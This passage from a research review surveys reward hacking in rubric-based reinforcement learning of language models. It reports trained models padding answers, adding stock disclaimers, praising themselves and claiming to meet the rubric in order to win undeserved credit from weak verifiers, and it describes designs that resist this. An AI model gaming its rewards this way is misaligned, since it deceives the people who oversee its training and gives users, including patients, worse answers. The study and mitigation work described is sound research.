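Suppose one answer in a hundred contains an empty phrase that the verifier mistakes for medical advice. On a benchmark with 1,000 answers, this causes ten false passes, which are easy to miss. But going through 12,500 training questions once, with 16 answers to each, produces 2,000 answers with that phrase, all rewarded more than they deserve. Training then makes the phrase more common, so the verifier rewards it more often. In experiments with judges of math answers, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) predicted which flaw a model would exploit first by multiplying how often the model already produced each flaw by how often the judge accepted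 it.

A model can also game a rubric by targeting its easy criteria, even when the verifier applies them correctly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the example of a reminder to stay hydrated, which can earn as many points as a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care. The model can include the reminder every time, but it may lack the clinical reasoning needed to make the decision.

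### A weak verifier, a strong one and a panel of three

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied how much of the rise in a model's rubric score reflects real improvement. Reward hacking means raising a reward without doing the task better, and rubric gaming is one form of it.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, twice on medical questions and twice on science questions. In each subject, one run used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and the other used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The four runs otherwise used the same settings. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large model-generated collection. The medical set had 12,519 training questions.

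Every 25 steps, the researchers saved a copy of the model and had it answer 300 test questions. A panel of three stronger models from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded these answers on the same criteria as the verifier. The panel had no influence on the training.

Their main measure, the exploitation rate, is the share of newly won credit that the panel rejects:

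$$E = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

$N_k$ is 1 if the verifier passes criterion $k$ now but failed it 25 steps earlier, and $J_k$ is 1 if all three panel members find that the answer doesn't meet the criterion. If the verifier newly passes ten criteria of equal weight and the panel unanimously rejects four of them, the rate is 40 percent.

The table compares this rate with each verifier's false passes on the untrained model's answers, measured against the panel's majority vote.

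| Training run | False passes before training, as a share of all verdicts | Share of newly won credit that the panel rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak verifier | 10.3% | Rises from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine, strong verifier | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, weak verifier | 19.8% | Rises from 63% to 75% |
| Science, strong verifier | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The 65 percent figure covers only credit won in the previous 25 steps, so it doesn't mean that two-thirds of the model's score was undeserved. The rate can also rise because a model has stopped improving: once it has learned most of what it can, genuine gains become rare and false passes make up a larger share of new credit. The strong-verifier runs don't rule this out as a partial explanation, because those models were still improving near the end.

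In medicine, the weak verifier's score kept rising until the end of training. The panel's score for the same model rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, but was down to 0.36 at step 450. The model's HealthBench score also rose, from 21.4 to 29.3 percent by step 200, and then fell to 27.7. The model trained with the strong verifier reached 31.9 percent on HealthBench and stayed close to that. By these measures, training with the weak verifier still improved on the original model, but more than half of the training was useless or slightly harmful.

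A developer might not have expected this from ordinary grading tests. Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the models' verdicts with about 3,200 medical experts' labels on answers by older GPT models. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3, GPT-OSS-120B 80.2, and the panel members between 79.7 and 80.9. GPT-4o-mini was only about four points behind GPT-OSS-120B, which costs substantially more to run.

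The same figures are a reason not to treat the panel's judgments as ground truth. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel's members did, so some of the credit the panel rejected in the strong-verifier runs may have been deserved. Counting only unanimous rejections reduces this problem but can also hide errors, because both verifiers and GPT-5.4 come from OpenAI, and any mistake they share is not counted.

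Each run used only one random seed, so the researchers didn't measure how much the results vary by chance. They did repeat the weak-verifier medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. Both started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points, as the smaller model had. Larger models got higher scores from the panel but were no less prone to exploiting the verifier.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect the problem without a panel. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then calculate the probability it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. In all four runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training. The weak verifier's score never gave such a signal.

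### Errors in applying the rubric

The four runs produced 53,447 cases in which the verifier gave new credit that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 summarized why each happened, and a smaller model sorted the summaries into three groups of similar size. The examples in the table are invented.

| Error | Share | Criterion | Answer that wrongly passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a compound criterion that is only partly met | 36.0% | Warns about bleeding and lists the signs to watch for | "Taking ibuprofen with warfarin can cause bleeding." |
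| Inferring content that the answer doesn't state | 34.6% | Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist first | "People on blood thinners should be careful with painkillers." |
| Accepting a loose match to the topic | 29.4% | States that ibuprofen can cause stomach bleeding | "Ibuprofen can be hard on the stomach." |

The first kind of error is surprising because the grading instructions told the verifier to pass a criterion only if the answer met every part of it. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these are general weaknesses of rubric checking, not quirks of one model. That is plausible, but GPT-5.4 was explaining disagreements in which it had sided with the panel, and the evidence covers only two verifiers, both from one developer.

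Fan and Yoon describe a real case of inferred content. A patient asks how often to go for checkups after getting a stent, and whether the schedule differs by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only notes that guidelines differ between regions and gives no schedule, yet the judge marks the criterion as met. The answer is cautious and contains nothing false, but it's useless to the patient.

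One test measured how often judges credit answers that lack what a criterion requires. It used 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training, from which GPT-5.5 deleted everything that could justify the credit for one criterion. GPT-4o-mini still passed 82.0 percent of them on that criterion, and GPT-5.4-mini passed 69.8 percent. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements, the figures were 93.1 and 95.0 percent, so removing the required content lowered the pass rates by only 11.1 and 25.2 points. The test probably overstates the error rate for ordinary answers, because it started with answers that a judge had already credited, and GPT-5.5 had nothing to delete where that credit was undeserved.

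Some trained models write answers that include claims to be correct or to meet the rubric. *OPD Before RL* (2026) searched for such answers and regraded them with a different model, which lowered the rubric score from 0.83 to 0.42. The second model may be a stricter judge, but that probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

### Gaps in the rubric itself

A model can also game a rubric that the verifier applies perfectly. Suppose an answer to the warfarin question meets every positive criterion and avoids the dangerous dose, but also recommends turmeric capsules, which can increase the risk of bleeding with warfarin. The answer scores 25 out of 25, and every verdict is correct. The rubric has no criterion about turmeric, because nobody can list every harmful statement an answer might contain.

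Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this kind of gaming by comparing the original model with the final one from the strong-verifier medical run on 500 questions. The three panel models judged the answers with the rubric and then without it. They preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when they didn't. Both kinds of judging produced a clear majority on 432 questions. The trained model won with the rubric and lost without it on 304 of those, while the reverse happened on 8.

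The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The table shows the average ratings.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model improved only in completeness. GPT-5.4's overall rating of the medical model fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak verifier. The strong verifier helped here too, but the rating still fell by 0.95 points.

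Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause is what the criteria reward. They sorted 12,956 criteria by what the judge has to check. Criteria that reward including something carried 90.2 percent of the weight, and those that reward avoiding something carried 8.6 percent. The table shows how often the answers met each type of criterion before and after training.

| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Original model | Trained model |
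|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style or formatting | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| A mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| No violation of a constraint | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| No factual errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

Safety disclaimers increased the most. One might expect a fixed medical rubric to encourage this kind of stock caution, but judges without a rubric didn't rate the answers as any safer. The caution was mild, since the trained model added warnings while its answers grew longer and more detailed, and nothing in these results suggests that it withheld information or refused to answer.

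The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Since the model is not given the rubric during training, its best strategy is to include anything a rubric might reward.

One result from the weak-verifier medical run fits this explanation. When the researchers showed the untrained model the criteria, the panel scored its answers at 0.75, about twice the best score any trained version reached without seeing the criteria. The model could already meet most of the criteria, so training mainly had to teach it to guess what they were.

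### How much the comparison can show

The judges without a rubric had instructions that favored shorter answers. They had to rate conciseness and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Their scale for factual correctness also counts errors, with a 5 for one or two and a 3 for three or four, so a longer answer with the same proportion of false claims gets a lower rating. This may have happened here, because as the model met more of the criteria that reward inclusion, its answers contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false didn't change. Penalizing the number of errors is reasonable in medicine, where one false statement can hurt someone. Still, the 78.4 percent partly reflects a choice about how to weigh completeness against length, and physicians or patients might choose differently.

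The evidence for the missing-criteria explanation is also only correlational, because Mahmoud and colleagues didn't retrain the model with more criteria about what to avoid. In a similar small-scale experiment, Gunjal and colleagues had removed the criteria about pitfalls, and the HealthBench score was 37.2 percent with or without them. They suspect that the model-written pitfalls were too vague to matter.

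The effect was weaker on HealthBench questions. The trained model won with the rubric and lost without it in 33 percent of the clear cases, compared with 70 percent before, and its overall rating without a rubric fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. Mahmoud and colleagues connect this to HealthBench's more balanced criteria, of which 22.5 percent by weight concern things to avoid. But these criteria can't explain the smaller drop in ratings, because the model never trained on them and the judges who gave the ratings didn't see them. A likelier reason is that the model's answers to these questions grew less, by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.8.

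### Repeats with other models and judges

*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found the same reversal with a different verifier, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The trained model beat the original in only 10.6 percent of comparisons on RubricHub's medical questions and 22.1 percent on HealthBench. The paper describes the usual rubric reward as recall without precision, because it measures how much of the wanted content an answer includes but not what share of the answer is wanted. Its instructions for judging without a rubric were the same as those used by Mahmoud and colleagues, so the result doesn't resolve the objection about length.

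*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports repeated training runs, with three seeds and two model sizes. In medicine, training raised the smaller model's HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of physicians' criteria, which cover whether the answer gets the main decision right. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

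The reversal isn't universal, however. The table shows how often two judges without a rubric preferred the original model in each subject.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Both judges assessed rubric training as clearly helping with writing, but in science they reached almost opposite conclusions about the same models. A single AI judge's preference is therefore weak evidence of whether a model got better.

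The same paper argues that the main cause is adding up points across criteria, rather than missing criteria. In its test on untrained answers, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. When the researchers kept every criterion word for word but gave credit only when an answer met a whole group of criteria, the model regained about a third of what it had lost on the physicians' criteria. Missing criteria therefore can't fully explain the loss in medicine, although about two-thirds of it remained.

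Including a criterion in a rubric doesn't guarantee that the model will learn to meet it. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) trained a model on chat rubrics that included conciseness criteria. The total score rose while the conciseness score steadily fell, apparently because longer responses scored higher on the heavily weighted criteria.

The reference graders in all these studies are AI models, which might mark down the trained models' style. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, argue that a fixed bias couldn't produce the pattern they saw. The score from their verifier, GPT-4o-mini, kept rising on difficult HealthBench questions, reaching 72 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's score for the same answers peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined. A judge that always scored ten points too low would lower the whole curve without changing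 its shape. But a judge that penalizes length would give lower scores as the answers got longer, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison alone can't exclude errors that change as the trained model changes.

### Planting a bias in the verifier

Real verifiers have many biases at once, and nobody knows an answer's true quality. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided part of this problem by adding a known bias to the reward. Their setup, called CHERRL, uses two judges:

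$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

$J_{\text{clean}}$ is an ordinary rubric score. The second judge checks only for one irrelevant feature and sets $b$ to 1 if the answer has it and 0 otherwise. The bonus size $\alpha$ was 0.5 in the main experiments. The researchers train the model on the combined score and track the clean score separately.

Researchers trained Qwen3-4B with rewards that gave a bonus for one of four planted preferences: particular words, phrases of blessing, a particular format, or answers that praise themselves. They tested each preference on HealthBench and on a set of instruction-following tasks. In six of the eight combinations, the model learned to collect the bonus while its clean score, which excludes the bonus, stalled or fell. It didn't learn to use blessings on the instruction-following tasks or the preferred format on HealthBench, probably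 because it rarely produced them there by chance.

| Task | Planted preference | Step at which gaming began | Odds ratio | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Particular format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
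| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |

The odds ratio covers the first 60 steps, before any gaming. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones. On both tasks, the model exploited a preference sooner when the feature was already more common in good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary training reinforces such a feature along with the good answers. With only three results per task, the pattern could be a coincidence, but it also held for smaller and larger bonuses.

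Without a planted bias, training raised the model's scores from 42.8 to 47.4 on HealthBench and from 31.7 to 33.3 on the instruction benchmark. Every planted bias reduced or eliminated that gain, and with the self-praise bias, both scores ended well below where they started.

Because the researchers added the bias themselves, these experiments show that a flaw in the verifier can cause rubric gaming, which could only be inferred from the studies of real verifiers. The experiments don't test the effect of gaps in the rubric. A bonus of 0.5 is large on a scale where Wang and colleagues count any score above 0.5 as a success, and a real judge's biases are probably smaller and less consistent. Most of the results come from one small model.

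The researchers didn't plant a preference for the judge's own style, although their method would allow it. Their results suggest that a model in training would pick up that style early if it is common among good answers, as it may well be when the judge is a strong model. The judge's favoritism would then be hard to see in the scores, because the answers would also be improving.

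## Rubric designs meant to resist gaming

When a rubric adds up points, a reply can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones. Consider two more replies to the warfarin question. The first says, "Check with your pharmacist before he takes anything new. Acetaminophen is a good choice for a sore knee." It never mentions bleeding, but it earns 7 + 5 + 3 = 15 of the 25 points, or 0.60. The second says, "No. Ibuprofen with warfarin can cause dangerous bleeding." It gives the warning the user most needs, but it earns only 10 + 3 = 13 points, or 0.52.

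A developer could give the warning more weight, but model-written rubrics often have about 30 criteria, and enough easy ones will outweigh almost any warning. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a design called ProRubric, which sorts the criteria into a few groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer satisfies everything in it:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

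Here $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, and $W_k$ is the group's total points, ignoring minus signs. The value $q_i$ is 1 if the answer meets a positive criterion or avoids a fault, and 0 otherwise, so a single 0 makes the whole product 0.

Suppose the warfarin rubric assigns 18 points to a safety group (warning of bleeding, not presenting a dose as safe), 12 to a next-steps group (advising the user to ask a doctor or pharmacist, suggesting acetaminophen), and 3 to plain language.

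| Reply | Sum | Grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist and acetaminophen, no bleeding warning | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Bleeding warning only | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Bleeding warning and acetaminophen, then a dose of ibuprofen as safe | 0.40 | 0.09 |

Grouping criteria also changes how much a model gains by learning the easy ones. Suppose a model makes the right emergency decision in 10 percent of its answers, and a rubric gives 10 points for that decision and 3 for a reminder to drink fluids. If the points are summed, always adding the reminder raises the average score by 3 points. If the two criteria form a group that gives 13 points only when both are met, always adding the reminder raises the average by just 1.3 points. Once the model always includes the reminder, each correct decision earns all 13 points.

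### Exams that face the same choice

Examiners call these two approaches compensatory and conjunctive scoring. As *Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals* explains, compensatory scoring bases the result on the total score, so a good performance in one part can offset a bad one in another. Conjunctive scoring requires candidates to pass every part. Health care educators often feel strongly that students should have to pass every part, but compensatory scoring tends to be more reliable.

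Strict rules that require an answer to meet every criterion in a group magnify small grading errors. Suppose a judge recognizes 95 percent of the criteria that an answer meets. If the answer meets all five criteria in a group and the errors are independent, the judge passes the group only 77 percent of the time.

A surgery exam shows how much the pass rate can depend on the strictness of the pass rule. In *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence*, 9 of 13 trainees passed on their total score. The same number passed when they also had to pass at least half of the eight stations. Only one trainee passed all eight, so a fully conjunctive rule, which requires passing every station, would have failed the other 12.

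Many real exams therefore combine strict requirements with more lenient ones. *Use of Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)* describes an exam in which health workers in Nigeria had to perform every critical step on a checklist correctly but only 80 percent of the others. *Documenting clinical performance problems among medical students* describes one at Michigan State University in which students had to show competence in communication, history-taking and physical examination to pass a case, but needed to pass only four of six cases. ProRubric is similarly strict within each group but adds up points across groups.

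Other researchers have added strict rules for critical criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for the final answer and the positive criteria. *RUBAS* (2026), a design for training safer agents, penalizes a whole dimension if the agent violates one non-negotiable criterion. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) links criteria in a graph so that, for example, credit for explaining a diagnosis could depend on the diagnosis being right.

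### Does grouping the criteria help?

To test ProRubric, researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions, with Doubao-mini as the verifier. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had turned each question's criteria into two to five paragraphs, one for each group of criteria. Each paragraph ended with a failure clause, a condition that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care.

The table shows each design's average scores over three training runs. "Appropriateness" is the score on the separate physicians' criteria. This score fell sharply after ordinary rubric training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the scores in both columns.

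| Training reward | Appropriateness | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with critical criteria weighted three times as heavily | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Sum, with half the maximum answer length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from 1 to 10 | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
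| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Changing the weights or the length limit made little difference, whereas every design that stopped awarding points for each criterion separately did much better. Strictness doesn't seem to explain the improvement, because a single overall score for the whole list did as well as ProRubric. In science, however, ProRubric recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness, while the simpler alternatives recovered at most 3.2.

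With a single group, all the answers to a question also got the same reward about two-thirds of the time, so the model had nothing to learn from them.

ProRubric reduces the damage but doesn't eliminate it. The trained model still scored 17 points below the untrained one on appropriateness, and its answers averaged about 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training. Some of the old incentives also remain. In tests on untrained answers, deleting the most important recommendation lowered the ProRubric score by 2.2 points, while naming one more relevant item raised it by 2.2, so a model could do both without changing its score.

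Judges without a rubric disagreed on whether ProRubric training had improved the medical answers. Leaving out ties and inconsistent verdicts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model 33 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 80 percent. The evidence that ProRubric beats an ordinary sum is stronger. When both trained models had to keep their answers under 2,048 tokens, ProRubric won 83 percent of the decided medical comparisons. On MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions, training on a sum lowered the model's score from 65.2 to 62.6, while training with ProRubric left it almost unchanged at 65.1.

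The best medical results in the paper came from training the model to imitate the answers that scored highest on the rubric out of six attempts, without using the rubric as a reward. The trained model's appropriateness rose to 66.3, well above the untrained model's, and its HealthBench score was about the same as ProRubric's. Its MedQA score fell by 5.7 points, and the answers it imitated may have come from a stronger model. Still, a rubric may be safer for selecting good answers than for rewarding a model over hundreds of training steps.

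### Making unnecessary text costly

Ryu and colleagues changed the reward so that padding and false statements lower it. Their design, called FORK, divides an answer into units of about one sentence. Each criterion has one credit, which the sentences that address it share equally, so five sentences repeating the bleeding warning get 0.2 each. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit is high enough, and precision $P$ is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. FORK then combines precision with $C$, the usual share of rubric points earned:

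$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,C}{\beta^2 P + C}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how much coverage matters relative to precision. With $\beta = 1$, an answer with coverage of 0.8 and precision of 0.2 scores 0.32, while the plain average would be 0.5.

Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions with FORK and had GPT-5.4 compare its answers with the untrained model's, without a rubric. The trained model's win rate was 68.0 percent, compared with 10.6 percent when trained with the usual reward. On HealthBench, the win rates were 74.1 and 22.1 percent. Answers were also shorter by a factor of 2.6, with similar rubric coverage. The objection about length applies here too, since FORK directly rewards concise answers, but they report that the trained model also won with other judging instructions.

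FORK can catch some errors that the rubric's writer didn't anticipate. Advice to take turmeric capsules, for example, would lower the score even though no criterion mentions turmeric. But a correct and useful warning that the rubric omits also counts as unnecessary, so with a poor rubric, FORK could teach a model to leave out good advice.

### Leaving out criteria at random

A model can exploit a criterion more easily if that criterion counts toward the reward at every step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues therefore ignore a random 30 or 50 percent of the criteria each time they calculate rewards. They grade all 16 answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison stays fair, and make a new random selection at the next step.

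Apart from the effects of rescaling, removing criteria this way doesn't change which answers training encourages on average. It adds noise, mostly for answers whose advantage depends on one heavily weighted criterion. An answer that is better on many criteria keeps its advantage whichever ones remain. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven explanation.

They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes, again with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the outside judge. The table shows average scores from late in training. ResearchQA is a benchmark of research questions.

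| Model and test | Without dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, HealthBench Hard | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4B, HealthBench Hard | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7B, HealthBench Hard | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8B, ResearchQA | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, ResearchQA | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, ResearchQA | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout mainly slows the decline that follows a model's best point. The 8B model peaked at 31.2 on HealthBench Hard without dropout and at 31.5 with 50 percent dropout. On ResearchQA, it reached 67.5 without dropout before collapsing. A developer who trained without dropout and stopped at the peak would therefore get a better model than one who trained with dropout to the end. But finding the peak requires a good outside judge, and dropout adds no overhead.

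The medical gains are also uncertain because nearly every figure comes from one training run. Yang and colleagues repeated the 4B medical run with 50 percent dropout, and the second run scored 23.1, no better than training without dropout. The ResearchQA gains are larger and more consistent.

Dropping criteria individually works poorly when several of them repeat the same requirement. One training rubric about a child's elbow injury has three criteria about the injury becoming rarer with age. At a 50 percent dropout rate, all three disappear together only one time in eight. "Block dropout" drops similar criteria together as a block, so the requirement disappears about half the time. It improved scores by 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout, but the 2.8-point gain comes from a comparison with a second ordinary-dropout run that had disappointing results.

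The opposite method, which gave more weight to the criteria that best distinguished the answers, scored 27.0 on HealthBench Hard, lower than making no change. Yang and colleagues suspect that those criteria were often the ones the model was learning to game.

### Balancing what the criteria measure

A rubric with twenty criteria about content and two about brevity pays much more for content, even if brevity matters to readers. Xia and colleagues, who had seen conciseness fall as the total score rose, sorted criteria into broad dimensions such as factual reliability and communication style. They then compared the answers to each question on one dimension at a time:

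$$A_{i,d} = \frac{r_{i,d} - \mu_d}{\sigma_d}$$

Here $r_{i,d}$ is answer $i$'s score on dimension $d$, and $\mu_d$ and $\sigma_d$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the answers' scores on it. The reward is the average of these values, so each dimension has equal influence regardless of how many criteria it contains.

They trained Qwen3-4B with GPT-4.1 mini as the verifier. Their comparison includes Rubric Dropout, so it also tests that method independently. The table again shows averages from late in training.

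| Test | Untrained | Sum | 50% dropout | Balanced dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 61.8 | 67.4 | 69.5 | 72.5 |
| ResearchQA (science) | 60.7 | 79.6 | 81.4 | 83.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 36.4 | 40.7 | 45.0 | 49.7 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 34.6 | 53.8 | 55.3 | 55.7 |

Balancing clearly outperformed dropout in chat and science but only barely in medicine, where the rubrics were already more balanced. The GPQA-Diamond result is the most convincing because it doesn't depend on a judge, although the test has only 198 questions.

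The standard deviation in the formula matters a great deal. When Xia and colleagues used a plain average of the dimension scores, the chat result fell to 64.8, below the result for the ordinary sum. A plain average gives more influence to dimensions on which answers differ widely than to those on which they are nearly tied. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) similarly argues that single criteria can contribute unequally, even with equal weights and a correct judge, because the judge's scores separate good from bad answers more widely on some criteria than on others. Its method limits each criterion's score before adding the scores up.

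Balancing can't supply a quality that the rubric leaves out. For chat, Xia and colleagues added a reward model trained on preferences between whole answers. They removed the part of its score that the rubric dimensions already predicted, and treated the rest as a hidden dimension. This raised the result to 79.6. But the preference model alone had reached 77.1, more than any rubric-only design. A rubric may therefore be a poor main reward for general chat, where good preference data exists. Some of the preference model's advantage could also come from favoring the same qualities as the benchmark's judge.

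### Repairing the criteria before training

A developer can also look for gaps in a rubric by trying to cheat it. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model write bad answers that still got full marks. For example, if a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only for "Paris", an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. If another judge confirmed that the flaw was serious, a repair step rewrote the rubric so that the bad answer lost points. The process stopped after seven rounds, or earlier if three rounds in a row produced no accepted change.

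On pairs of answers for which the better one was already known, rubrics that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote directly picked the better answer 70.1 percent of the time, compared with 74.0 percent for the best earlier method and 77.1 percent for RubricArmor. Most of RubricArmor's gain depended on having the model write actual bad answers. When the model only described possible flaws, the revised rubrics reached 71.7 percent. The repaired rubrics were only slightly longer, growing from an average of 4.4 criteria to 4.7 on one set of tests.

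The evidence from training is weaker. The researchers trained three Qwen models on 2,000 everyday requests. RubricArmor had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, but in eight of those it led the next-best method by less than a point. It led in all six comparisons that adjusted for length or style, which suggests that the models weren't just writing longer answers. However, the researchers didn't directly measure how much the models gamed their rubrics.

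### Updating the criteria during training

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, add criteria during training because an attacker can't anticipate everything a model will learn to do. At each step, o3-mini compares answers from the current model with answers from an earlier version and turns important differences into new criteria, about eight per question. For example, if the model has started to praise its own answers, a new criterion can address that. Rezaei and colleagues prove that the possible error in a training update shrinks as the total weight of the missing criteria falls. The proof assumes the added criteria are good, which depends on o3-mini.

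Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with OnlineRubrics, on expert and general questions that had human-written rubrics, improved results by up to 8 percent over fixed rubrics across several tests. But in a later comparison, Ryu and colleagues found that rewards based on rubric coverage, including OnlineRubrics, made models worse at meeting criteria about what to avoid.

MetaRubric, by Fan and Yoon, changes both the criteria and the way the judge applies them. For each criterion, the judge gives separate scores for whether the answer meets it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports that content. The answer gets the lowest of the three. Between training stages, a model also clarifies vague wording, for example by changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location." The model keeps a change only if it makes a panel of judges agree better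 with the verifier and a review finds the meaning unchanged.

Fan and Yoon tested MetaRubric on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions answered yes, no or maybe. Compared with ordinary GRPO training, it raised accuracy from 72.4 to 78.4 percent for Qwen3-4B, from 70.0 to 76.8 for Qwen3-8B, and from 51.6 to 72.0 for a small Gemma model. But other training algorithms achieved most of this gain without MetaRubric's changes. The best of them reached 76.6, 76.6 and 70.8 percent, so MetaRubric led by 1.8, 0.2 and 1.2 points. Each result comes from one training run, so those leads could be due to chance.

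When Fan and Yoon trained a fresh Qwen3-4B with the final rubric alone, its accuracy on HealthBench Hard reached 9.0, compared with 10.6 for ordinary training with the original rubric and 13.0 for MetaRubric. They suggest that the criteria a model needs late in training may be the wrong ones to start with, in which case developers can't reuse an adapted rubric for their next model.

### Which flaw each design addresses

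| Design | Main target | Evidence from outside the training setup |
|---|---|---|
| ProRubric | How points combine | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna, MedQA answers |
| FORK | How points combine, and errors the rubric omits | GPT-5.4 |
| Rubric Dropout | Reliance on particular criteria | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPQA-Diamond answers |
| Balanced dimensions | How points combine | Benchmark judges, GPQA-Diamond answers |
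| RubricArmor | Missing or vague criteria | GPT-4.1, pairs with a known better answer |
| OnlineRubrics | Missing criteria | Gemini 2.5 Pro, public benchmarks |
| MetaRubric | Judge errors and vague criteria | GPT-5.5, PubMedQA answers |

Only MetaRubric deals directly with a judge that gives credit for missing content. Grouping can limit the damage, since an answer earns nothing from a false pass if it fails another criterion in the same group. But if the falsely passed criterion is the only one in the group that the answer should have failed, the answer earns all of the group's points. Mahmoud and colleagues found both judge errors and gaps in the rubric, so a developer probably needs more than one of these designs, but researchers have hardly tested combinations.

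The outside judges are not equally independent. GPT-4.1, which evaluated the models trained with RubricArmor, comes from the same developer as the GPT-4.1 mini verifier. This matters because a model that learns to satisfy one judge may also satisfy related ones. In the ProRubric experiments, the advantage over the ordinary sum was 10.8 points when DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged, but 6.1 when the judge was Doubao-lite, which is related to the training verifier. On nearly half of the physicians' criteria, Doubao-lite passed the sum-trained model's answer and DeepSeek failed it, up from about a quarter before training.

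None of these studies had people compare the trained models' answers. The closest is a check of DeepSeek-V4-Pro against physicians' verdicts on older answers, where its agreement score was 0.62 and the average physician's was 0.65. That makes DeepSeek-V4-Pro a reasonable judge in general, but the check doesn't show how well it grades answers from models that have learned to exploit rubrics.

### Could these designs reduce self-preference?

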